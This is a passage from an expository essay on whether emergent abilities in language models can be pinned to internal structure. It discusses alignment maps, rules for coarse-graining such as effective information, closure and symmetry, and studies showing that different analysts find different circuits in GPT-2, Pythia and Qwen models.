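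Sutter and colleagues tried this on four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million had not. With random weights, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size. Even the two trained models that could not do the task could be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately than their random versions.

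The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network can do the task. To match the algorithm fully, a network must also be right when nothing is swapped. But the experiments scored only runs with a swap, so a map could supply the answers for a network that could not do the task. The training curves fit this explanation. Accuracy often stayed low for a long time and then jumped, and on the smallest random model the error was flat between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps before it suddenly dropped. The network's weights were frozen, so training changed only the map. Under a score-based definition, the map's own ability might have looked emergent.

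### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. The network saw three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R mean that the first, second and third pairs match. The network had to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which always gives the same output as "Q and (P or R)". But the two formulas suggest different algorithms, with different internal variables.

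The researchers trained a network to hold the variables of the algorithm "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm had perfect accuracy in that layer, while a rival algorithm had only about 75%. When they trained a network on the rival instead, the rival had perfect accuracy and the first algorithm had about 65%. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared. The researchers could identify the right algorithm with linear maps both times, but the training had made this easier by putting each variable in its own set of neurons.

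Linear maps can also miss a real variable. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that memorise sequences using an "onion" arrangement, where the direction of an activation pattern encodes a symbol and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position. As of 2025, they knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear maps can produce false positives too. Some of them link causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable the analyst was looking for. In one test, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. The network might still represent grammatical number properly somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly, so the paper recommends harder tests and more flexible maps when simple methods fail, rather than a ban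 on non-linear maps.

Other work restricts the maps or narrows the conclusions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot stretch the activations, which should stop a map from amplifying a faint signal that the network barely uses, though several alignments may still pass. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

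### Charging for complexity

Another option, similar to Dennett's accounting, is to allow any map but penalize it for complexity. This would exclude the map in the proof if it were a table with billions of entries, but it might not exclude a compact map that runs the algorithm itself. Column addition is simple, so a map that recovered the two numbers from the activations and then added them column by column could be quite short. The problem is worst for simple algorithms, which are the ones internal-structure definitions look for.

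Linear maps can also be large. The 410-million-weight Pythia model has 1,024 activations for each token in a layer, and a rotation of them has more than 500,000 adjustable numbers. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Researchers had the same difficulty with probes. A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised them. A probe's success on a real task is therefore more informative if the same kind of probe does badly on a control task. Other researchers measured the trade-off between a probe's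 complexity and its accuracy, or the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never settled on one solution.

### New inputs and untrained networks

A map that has only memorised its training data should fail on new inputs, but whether it does depends on how new they are. In the main language-model experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-weight model with names that were not in the map's training data, they could no longer find an alignment for the random version, even with complex maps. For the trained version, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps scored reasonably well. The paper's main text mentions only the failure, but the contrast between the two versions is more informative, because we would expect it if the trained model used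 the variable and the random one did not.

The matching-pairs results are a reason not to rely on this test alone. The objects in that task were lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly all new, yet the maps still scored over 80% on random networks. The maps had apparently learned a general rule about matching, which would let them pass any test where that rule works. A harder test would use objects of a different kind, such as numbers outside the training range.

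Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by whether it generalises. They accept that, according to the theorem, a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs if the maps are unrestricted, because each map lets an analyst control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, because a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new situations, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

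Krakauer and colleagues could therefore treat an alignment as showing only that a description is possible. They could then count an ability as emergent only if the description also predicted behaviour on inputs the analyst had not used to find it.

Comparing the trained network with a random one shows how much of the score comes from the map. On the matching-pairs task, the most complex maps score over 80% on random networks, so less than 20 percentage points can be due to training. For indirect object identification with the original names, the trained model with 410 million weights has no advantage over its random version, and the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights do worse than theirs. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training these two small models squeeze their activations into a few directions, which makes it harder for a map to recover the input. The comparison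 therefore depends partly on how easily a map can recover the input, and partly on whether the network uses the algorithm.

Random networks are also a useful check on other tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will mean something to a human reader, and they often use another language model to score how interpretable the features are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate trained networks from random ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training created a new representation.

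### Simpler maps as training proceeds

Measuring how complex a map must be to fit the model may be more useful than penalizing complex maps. The 410-million-weight Pythia model began to perform indirect object identification at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the random starting point, so its accuracy was no evidence of what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The network in the matching-pairs task showed a similar trend.

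One could therefore measure how simple a map can be while still reaching, say, 95% accuracy at each checkpoint. An internal-structure definition based on this measure would treat emergence as a matter of degree, given by how much simpler the map from activations to algorithm had become since training began. The random network would serve as the baseline, and the existence of a perfect but enormous map would no longer matter.

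This measure would still depend on how researchers rank maps by complexity and how well they train the maps. In a repeat of the experiment on five training runs of the 410-million-weight model, even a non-linear map failed to align with one model that had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to poor training of the map. The simplest map found gives only an upper limit on the true complexity, because the search can miss a simpler one.

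The trend can also reverse. In one experiment on the task with three pairs, linear maps for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" became more accurate in the later layers and then less accurate, while non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect. The network may have moved from a simple encoding to a more complicated one without losing the algorithm, in which case it would be wrong to conclude from the linear maps that the representation was disappearing. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the language model on the task, so they too may have learned part of it themselves.

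## Can a rule pick the coarse-graining in advance?

An analyst who limits herself to simple alignment maps has fewer descriptions to choose from, but she still starts with an ability and looks for variables that fit it. Complexity scientists have proposed rules for choosing a coarse-graining based only on how a system's states lead to one another, without reference to any ability. Such a rule would answer the objection that the variables were selected after the fact. It would also make claims of emergence easier to refute, because the chosen variables might be unrelated to the ability.

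*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a four-state system that is enough to show how these rules work. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three states, including its current one, with probability 1/3 each. Once in state 4, it never leaves. To predict its future, we only need to know whether it is in state 4, so the sensible grouping is {1,2,3},{4}. There are 15 ways to divide four states into groups, and a good rule should pick this one without further input.

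### Groupings that predict their own future

The most basic requirement is closure, also known as lumpability. A grouping is closed if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. In symbols, if x and x′ belong to the same group, then for every group G

P(next state is in G | x) = P(next state is in G | x′).

The current group then screens off the exact state for the purpose of predicting the next group.

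The grouping {1,2,3},{4} passes because a system in state 1, 2 or 3 always stays in that group. The grouping {1,4},{2,3} fails because the chance that the next state is in {1,4} depends on whether the system is in state 1 or state 4. The chance is 1/3 from state 1 and 1 from state 4.

Six of the 15 groupings pass. They are the one that keeps all four states separate, the three that merge just two of states 1, 2 and 3, the sensible grouping, and the one that puts all the states together. The last passes in every system, because predicting that the system will be in the only group is always correct. Closure therefore needs at least one more condition to exclude that grouping.

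Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for closed groupings in the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map from blocks to a smaller set of symbols. Running the automaton for N steps and then applying the map had to give the same result as applying the map first and then running a simpler automaton for one step. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every map onto two symbols, including 65,534 maps for the four-cell blocks.

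With these and other searches, Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 automata, and they suspect they missed the other 16 only because they lacked computing power. One of the 240 was Rule 146, whose patterns look random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow the much simpler Rule 128, in which black regions shrink at a steady rate. But Rule 146 also has a closed description that keeps nearly all the detail, reducing the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 62 symbols. They conclude that the system determines which descriptions are valid, and the observer is free to choose among them.

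Some valid descriptions are useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row, but it can never produce a certain five-cell pattern, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. Suppose we put that pattern in one group and all the others in a second. This grouping is closed, and it correctly predicts that every block will soon be in the second group and stay there. But the prediction gives us no information about what Rule 110 is computing. Numerical experiments on automata with more colours suggested that nearly all of them have a closed coarse-graining at a large enough scale. Closure is therefore weak evidence of emergence, even after we exclude the grouping that puts every pattern in one group.

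Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, propose a way to choose among closed groupings. An observer starts with the quantities she can measure and wants to predict. If the current readings do not predict the next ones as well as possible, she divides her groups more finely until they do. Exactly one coarsest grouping meets this condition.

Suppose she can tell only whether the system is in state 4. Her groups are {1,2,3} and {4}, which are already closed, so she stops there. If her instrument instead distinguishes {1,4} from {2,3}, she has to separate state 1 from state 4, and she ends with {1}, {2,3} and {4}. Each result correctly answers a different question, and Shalizi and Moore hold that "Nature has no preferred questions".

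The obvious thing to measure in a language model is its answer, so the analyst would still have to specify the ability before applying this rule. The rule would nonetheless remove most of her freedom, because how the system works determines the remaining choices once she has chosen what to predict.

### Scoring the groupings

Hoel offers a rule that does not need a question. It gives every grouping a score, called effective information, and picks the highest. To calculate the score, imagine putting the system in each of its states with equal probability and watching where it goes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the starting state and the next one, or how much knowing the start reduces uncertainty about what follows:

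EI = H(next) − H(next | start),

where H is uncertainty measured in bits.

In the detailed system, each of the four starting states has probability 1/4. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy, H(next), is 2 bits. If the starting state is known to be 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. If it is known to be 4, there is no uncertainty about the next state. The average uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

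The grouped system has two starting points, {1,2,3} and {4}, with probability 1/2 each. Each leads only to itself. H(next) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains once the start is known, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

He explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy telephone line. A sender who chooses among all four states tries to send 2 bits per step but makes many errors, because the receiver cannot tell which of the first three states the sender chose. A sender who chooses between the groups sends only 1 bit per step, so a 12-bit message takes 12 steps instead of 6, but every bit arrives correctly.

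Effective information works well as a selection rule here. The sensible grouping has the highest score of all 15 groupings. The grouping {1,4},{2,3} scores only 0.08 bits, and the single all-inclusive group scores zero, so the rule needs no special condition to exclude it.

### Where the extra information comes from

The grouped system gains 0.19 bits because its starting weights are different. Equal weights on four states put 3/4 of the total on {1,2,3}, but equal weights on two groups put only 1/2 there. If the groups keep their original weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the score is

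−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.81 bits,

exactly what the detailed system scored. The reverse also holds. If the detailed system starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and in state 4 with probability 1/2, it too scores 1 bit. The same is true in general: merging states while keeping the weights fixed can never increase mutual information. Every gain in effective information therefore depends on a change of weights.

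Critics have concentrated on this step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned it soon after Hoel's paper appeared. In 2022, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected that the equal weights come from outside the system under study. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst concluded that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what observers can learn from an intervention.

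Hoel had acknowledged the change of weights, writing that a coarse model can "warp" the distribution of interventions. He defends equal weights by analogy with randomised trials, in which experimenters assign treatments at random so that the results reflect what the treatments do, not how often people receive them. He answers the objection that an experimenter imposes the weights by arguing that nature can also intervene on a system with statistical regularity, sometimes in a way that matches a coarse description. But in that case, whether a system shows emergence would depend partly on its surroundings.

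Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, adds that weights have to differ between scales. Otherwise, anyone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the atoms involved. This is a good reason to treat "on" and "off" equally when we already know that they are the right variables. It is less convincing as part of a rule for discovering the right variables, because the candidate groupings are then compared using different weights.

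His other reply is that the effect does not depend on effective information. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), by Comolatti and Hoel, compared eight measures of causation from different fields and found gains at the larger scale with all of them. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, accepts this as evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one measure. The one exception, as the critics would expect, was that effective information showed no gain when states were weighted by how often they actually occurred.

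### Hoel's later score

The 2025 version replaces effective information with a score that is more robust to the choice of weights. One form divides the effective information by log₂ n, where n is the number of states or groups, to give the fraction of the maximum possible effective information that a description achieves. The detailed system scores 0.81/2 = 0.41, and the sensible grouping scores 1/1 = 1.

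With the original weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the coarse description still scores 0.81, about twice the score of the detailed one. Hoel is right that the gain no longer depends on changing the weights. But both descriptions now carry the same 0.81 bits, and the coarse one scores higher only because the calculation divides by 1 instead of 2. The new score therefore shows that the coarse description wastes less of its capacity, whereas the old claim was that it carries more information about cause and effect.

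The table gives the results for five of the 15 groupings.

| Grouping | Closed? | Effective information (bits) | The same with original weights | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1},{2},{3},{4} | yes | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| {1,2},{3},{4} | yes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| {1,2,3},{4} | yes | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| {1,4},{2,3} | no | 0.08 | 0.08 | excluded |
| {1,2,3,4} | yes | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

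Shalizi and Moore had already proposed something similar. They require an emergent description to be more efficient than the finer one, meaning that a larger share of the information in its current state helps predict the future. They put this share at 0.87 for the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, measured every millisecond, and at 0.5 for the exact state of its molecules over a nanosecond. In the four-state system, if all the states are equally common, the share rises from 0.41 for the exact state to 1 for the sensible grouping.

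The later score also detects emergence in a case where effective information does not. Hoel considers eight states in two blocks of four, where each state moves to any member of its own block with equal probability. The two blocks are the obvious large-scale variables, but effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The later score rises from 0.33 to 1. The four-state system shows emergence under the original theory only because its groups are unequal in size.

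Another change shows that the original rule ignores closure. Suppose state 3 instead moves to state 4 with probability 0.1 and to each of the first three states with probability 0.3. The grouping {1,2,3},{4} is then no longer closed, because the system can move directly to state 4 from state 3 but not from state 1 or 2. The original theory scores it by averaging over the three states, and the grouping still ranks first, with 0.89 bits against 0.73 for the detailed system. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* reports Eberhardt and Lee's criticism that maximising effective information can introduce errors into the large-scale dynamics, and that the rule does not count these errors.

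The 2025 version discards groupings that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. If researchers apply this condition strictly, they will reject {1,2,3},{4} even when the chance of escape from state 3 is one in a million. If they allow small errors, they have to set a limit on them. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* defines approximate closure by a tolerance that the researcher sets beforehand, so the definition again depends on a threshold.

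The later theory also puts less emphasis on finding a single best scale. It measures the gain each scale adds along a path of successive mergers. If we first merge states 1 and 2 and then add state 3, the first merger adds 0.17 and the second adds 0.42. Two other paths, which begin by merging 1 and 3 or 2 and 3, give the same figures. In less regular systems the paths can differ, and Hoel lists the need to choose one as a limitation.

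### Grouping states by symmetry

A different kind of rule uses no score at all. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, groups states that play interchangeable roles. A symmetry here is a way of relabelling the states that leaves every transition probability unchanged. If g is the relabelling, then

P(g(y) | g(x)) = P(y | x)

for all states x and y. The rule puts two states in the same group if some symmetry turns one into the other.

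Rosas proves that groupings made this way are always closed when the system's next state depends only on its current one. Suppose a symmetry maps state 1 to state 2. Each move from state 1 then has an equally likely counterpart from state 2. The symmetry maps every state to one in the same group, so each move and its counterpart end in the same group. The two states therefore have the same chance of reaching any given group.

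In the four-state system, we can rearrange the labels 1, 2 and 3 in any of six ways without changing the probabilities. No symmetry moves state 4, because it is the only state the system cannot leave. Using all six rearrangements gives the grouping {1,2,3},{4}, while using only the swap of 1 and 2 gives {1,2},{3},{4}. The symmetries produce five groupings in all, which include every closed grouping except the one that puts all four states together.

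In Ehrenfest's model of gas in two connected chambers, the approach recovers a familiar variable from physics, the number of particles in the first chamber. At each step, at most one particle changes chamber. With 50 particles there are 2⁵⁰ exact states, or about a million billion. The particles are interchangeable, so the full set of symmetries leaves only 51 groups of states, one for each possible number. Rosas estimates that a supercomputer would need around 40,000 years to update an observer's beliefs about the exact state once, but only a few femtoseconds to update beliefs about the number.

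But the 51 groups are only one level of a hierarchy. If we allow swaps only within the first 25 particles and within the last 25, we get 676 groups, each defined by how many particles from each half are in the first chamber. That description is also closed. The symmetries provide a list of levels and the relations between them, but someone who wants a single level still has to choose one.

The coarsest level is not always a good choice. Suppose a clock has four states and steps from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Moving every label forward by one leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so the full set of symmetries puts all four states in one group, which no longer tracks the time. Using only the shift by two gives the groups {1,3} and {2,4}, which distinguish odd from even states, and the current group fully determines the next. Effective information is instead highest for the original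 four states, at 2 bits, because any grouping of them has at most three groups and so can score at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Exact symmetry can also miss good groupings. We could change the probabilities of moving among states 1, 2 and 3 so that no two of them behave alike. As long as none of them leads to state 4, the grouping {1,2,3},{4} remains closed, but no symmetry produces it. Rosas acknowledges that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for closure. He also notes that any grouping can come from relabellings that shuffle the states within each group. The rule is selective only because it requires the relabellings to preserve the system's dynamics.

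### Relative to a map and an attribute

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, published in November 2026, treats these disagreements as a normal consequence of asking different questions. It defines emergence relative to a chosen map from a detailed description to a coarse one, and a chosen attribute, which is any property one can compare between descriptions. The map must belong to a class the researcher permits and do more than rename the states. Emergence is present if the attribute improves in the coarse description. Once the researcher has fixed the map, the attribute and the permitted class, others can check the result.

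One of its examples, which involves no dynamics, starts with irregular 81-cornered polygons and averages each run of nine neighbouring corners to make nine-cornered ones. Two attributes measure a shape's distance from perfect symmetry, one for rotations and one for reflections. In one polygon both distances fall, so symmetry emerges. In another, the distance for reflections falls from 0.531 to 0.042 while the distance for rotations rises from 7.163 to 7.843. This polygon fails if emergence requires both distances to fall, but a researcher interested only in reflections would say it passes.

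Choosing the map that maximises the attribute makes the verdict depend less on the observer, but the paper stresses that the best map may not be unique and may not show emergence. In the four-state system, if we allow only descriptions with three groups, merging states 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 gives the same maximum of 0.92 bits of effective information. In the clock, even the highest-scoring grouping scores below the detailed system, so it does not show emergence.

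It may be possible to measure emergence without choosing a grouping. The paper describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to find how many independent directions matter in the table of transition probabilities. For the four-state system, the singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Dropping the zeros raises the average to 1, and the method counts this rise of 0.5 as the degree of emergence. The method doesn't search through groupings, but it needs a cutoff for values that are small but not exactly zero. Finding the groups themselves takes a further step.

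The paper acknowledges that, with such a general definition, a claim of emergence may only restate that researchers' preferred description scores well on their preferred measure, unless they have independent reasons for their choices. It recommends justifying the attribute and the permitted maps before looking for a favourable coarse-graining, then checking the result on separate data.

### What remains to be chosen

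With a fixed rule, the analyst no longer chooses the grouping herself. If she commits to effective information, she cannot pick {1,4},{2,3} just because it suits an ability she has already observed. She still chooses the inputs to the rule, and some of those choices affect the result as much as choosing the grouping would.

For example, Hoel's original rule needs equal weights on all states, which is easy when there are four. A network's activations are continuous, and where they have no upper or lower limit, no probability distribution can give every value equal weight. The analyst then has to choose a range or use the activations that occur on some collection of texts, and the score depends partly on which range or texts she chooses.

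She also has to decide what counts as a state. The four-state system comes with its states listed, but a network's activations can be described neuron by neuron or in rotated coordinates, for one layer or for several. These decisions are part of choosing the permitted maps in the definition of emergence. The choice of attribute likewise determines how to measure simplicity and prediction, and a tolerance for closure or a cutoff for singular values is also a threshold.

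Computing power limits what a rule can achieve in practice. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and 20 states in more than 50 trillion. Hoel says searching every grouping is not feasible for larger systems and suggests shortcuts, such as stopping when further mergers add little, though these can miss the best grouping.

Most of these rules also judge a grouping by how well it predicts its own next state, whereas an internal-structure definition requires the variables to explain an ability. The useless grouping for Rule 110 shows that a grouping can meet the first standard without meeting the second. None of these rules replaces interventions as a test of whether the network uses the variables.

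The advantage is that she can make the remaining choices once and keep them for every network and ability. If she fixes the states, weights, attribute and tolerance before she looks at any test scores, the rule will produce the same variables whether the ability is addition or translation. Those variables could then fail to predict the ability, a failure that is hard to detect when the map is chosen to fit the ability.

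## Do different analysts find the same structure in the same network?

Researchers who study trained networks have no shared rule for choosing a coarse-graining. They use different tools, each with its own settings, so only experiments can show whether their results agree. If the structure an analyst finds depends on her settings, so does her verdict on whether an ability is emergent.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

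Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes. Others start with an algorithm and use swap interventions to look for the parts of the network that hold its variables.

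The main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms that would fit in a network of this depth.

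When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. An interpretation of a circuit assigns each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two of the 56. Both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in 159 places altogether.

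Some of these alternatives arise because the method treats neurons as true-or-false variables even when they can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the analyst counts anything above 0 as true, the neuron is an OR gate. If she counts only 2 as true, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations can pass if the rest of the circuit can be made to fit, but the ambiguity disappears if she simply describes the neuron as adding its inputs. The two rival algorithms are harder to dismiss in this way, because both also passed an intervention test.

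As the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation, so the criteria are not always met, but no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity either.

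XOR has only four distinct inputs, so few tests could rule out a wrong explanation. Language models process far more varied inputs and perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

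### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured agreement between analyses of a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second analyst using the same tool would report a different one.

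Anyone searching for a circuit must decide how to score the importance of each connection, what signal to substitute when switching a connection off, and how to judge whether the circuit is good enough. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published implementations, and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold.

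A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It said whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible statements. The flip rate F is the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that led to statement c. If three of four analysts agree and the fourth does not, F is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs disagree.

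For GPT-2, the flip rate F was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Standardising any one choice did not solve the problem. Even with the most influential choice, the measure of circuit quality, held fixed, the flip rate was 59.4%.

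Much of the disagreement was about size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. When Mahale compared the full statements for same-size circuits, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. The circuits therefore contain information about the network.

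These averages conceal large differences between circuits of different sizes:

| Connections in the circuit | Combinations of settings | Pairs that disagree | Pairs that disagree, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits all lead to the same statement, which lowers the average. Random circuits all lead to the same statement once they have about 1,000 connections, because by then their connections involve every component of the network. This is why medium-sized random circuits appear more stable than discovered circuits of the same size. The overall advantage of discovered circuits comes mainly from those with only 10 connections.

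But the smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate on the task, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. They probably passed because more than half of the surviving combinations scored a circuit by how much performance fell without it. A few connections can be necessary for a task without being enough to perform it. Krakauer and colleagues ask for a mechanism that accounts for the model's success, and a circuit with chance accuracy would not qualify. The 73.2% figure may therefore overstate how much analysts would disagree if they accepted only circuits that can do the task. Larger circuits were more accurate, but 57% of pairs still disagreed at 2,000 connections.

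The experiment covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on the 160-million-weight Pythia model, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Disagreement about connections matters less if the different circuits compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that they often do. The models saw a sequence of words, then its first five words again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using the same task and tool and varying only how common the words were.

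Even circuits found with equally common words shared, on average, only 79% of their connections in the smallest model and 39% in the largest. Circuits found with rare words also tended to be larger, so Makou and colleagues tested whether the models process rare words differently. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuit for one level of word frequency and found that these helped 81% to 97% as much at other levels as at their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words also suggested that the models represented them interchangeably.

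The tests could detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, they used their method to identify different circuits with different functions.

Mahale responds that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, barely more than chance given how often each was right. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. But a kappa near zero doesn't show that the circuits used different methods. Two circuits could use the same method, each answer 95% of examples correctly, and still have a kappa near zero because they made errors on different examples. Circuits that were only guessing would also have a kappa near zero.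 Swap interventions would be a better test of whether the methods differ.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each performed the task perfectly with every connection outside it switched off. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism for a behaviour rather than the only one.

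This search shares a weakness with flexible alignment maps. Choosing which of more than 32,000 connections to keep is a kind of training, and the chosen connections may do the task in a way that the intact network does not. The result is strong evidence that good performance does not identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses two separate mechanisms.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

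In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, copied the activations of 12 selected neurons, and pasted them into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model came to prefer the first-step answer. Pasting in the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped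 the answer.

The neurons' effects were mostly additive, which offers a simpler explanation for these subsets than rival mechanisms. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 4 points and each of the 12 neurons shifts its preference by 1.1 points towards "Simba". Any four neurons will then flip the answer, so there are 495 smallest subsets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. Two analysts could name entirely different neurons, but they would agree if they both measured the total shift. Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference, compared with 4 of the 13 where it had a strong one. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data.

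An earlier experiment in the same paper is more troubling. A smaller Qwen model answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were close to additive, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones. Someone applying the usual checks might conclude that these neurons helped the model recall capitals.

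But replacing these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly carry information about any particular city, even though the model needed the neurons to answer. For an internal-structure definition, switching off a supposed representation is therefore a poor test of whether the network uses it, and swapping in activations from another question is a better one.

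### Sparse autoencoders

The experiments so far looked for structure among a network's own neurons and connections. These may be the wrong units, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers work with the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a vector of activations x, which might contain 4,000 numbers, and produces a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, f_m, almost all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each feature, in proportion to its strength:

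x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping few features active, for example at most 64 at a time. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Researchers look afterwards at the texts that activate each one, and might find that they all mention jazz.

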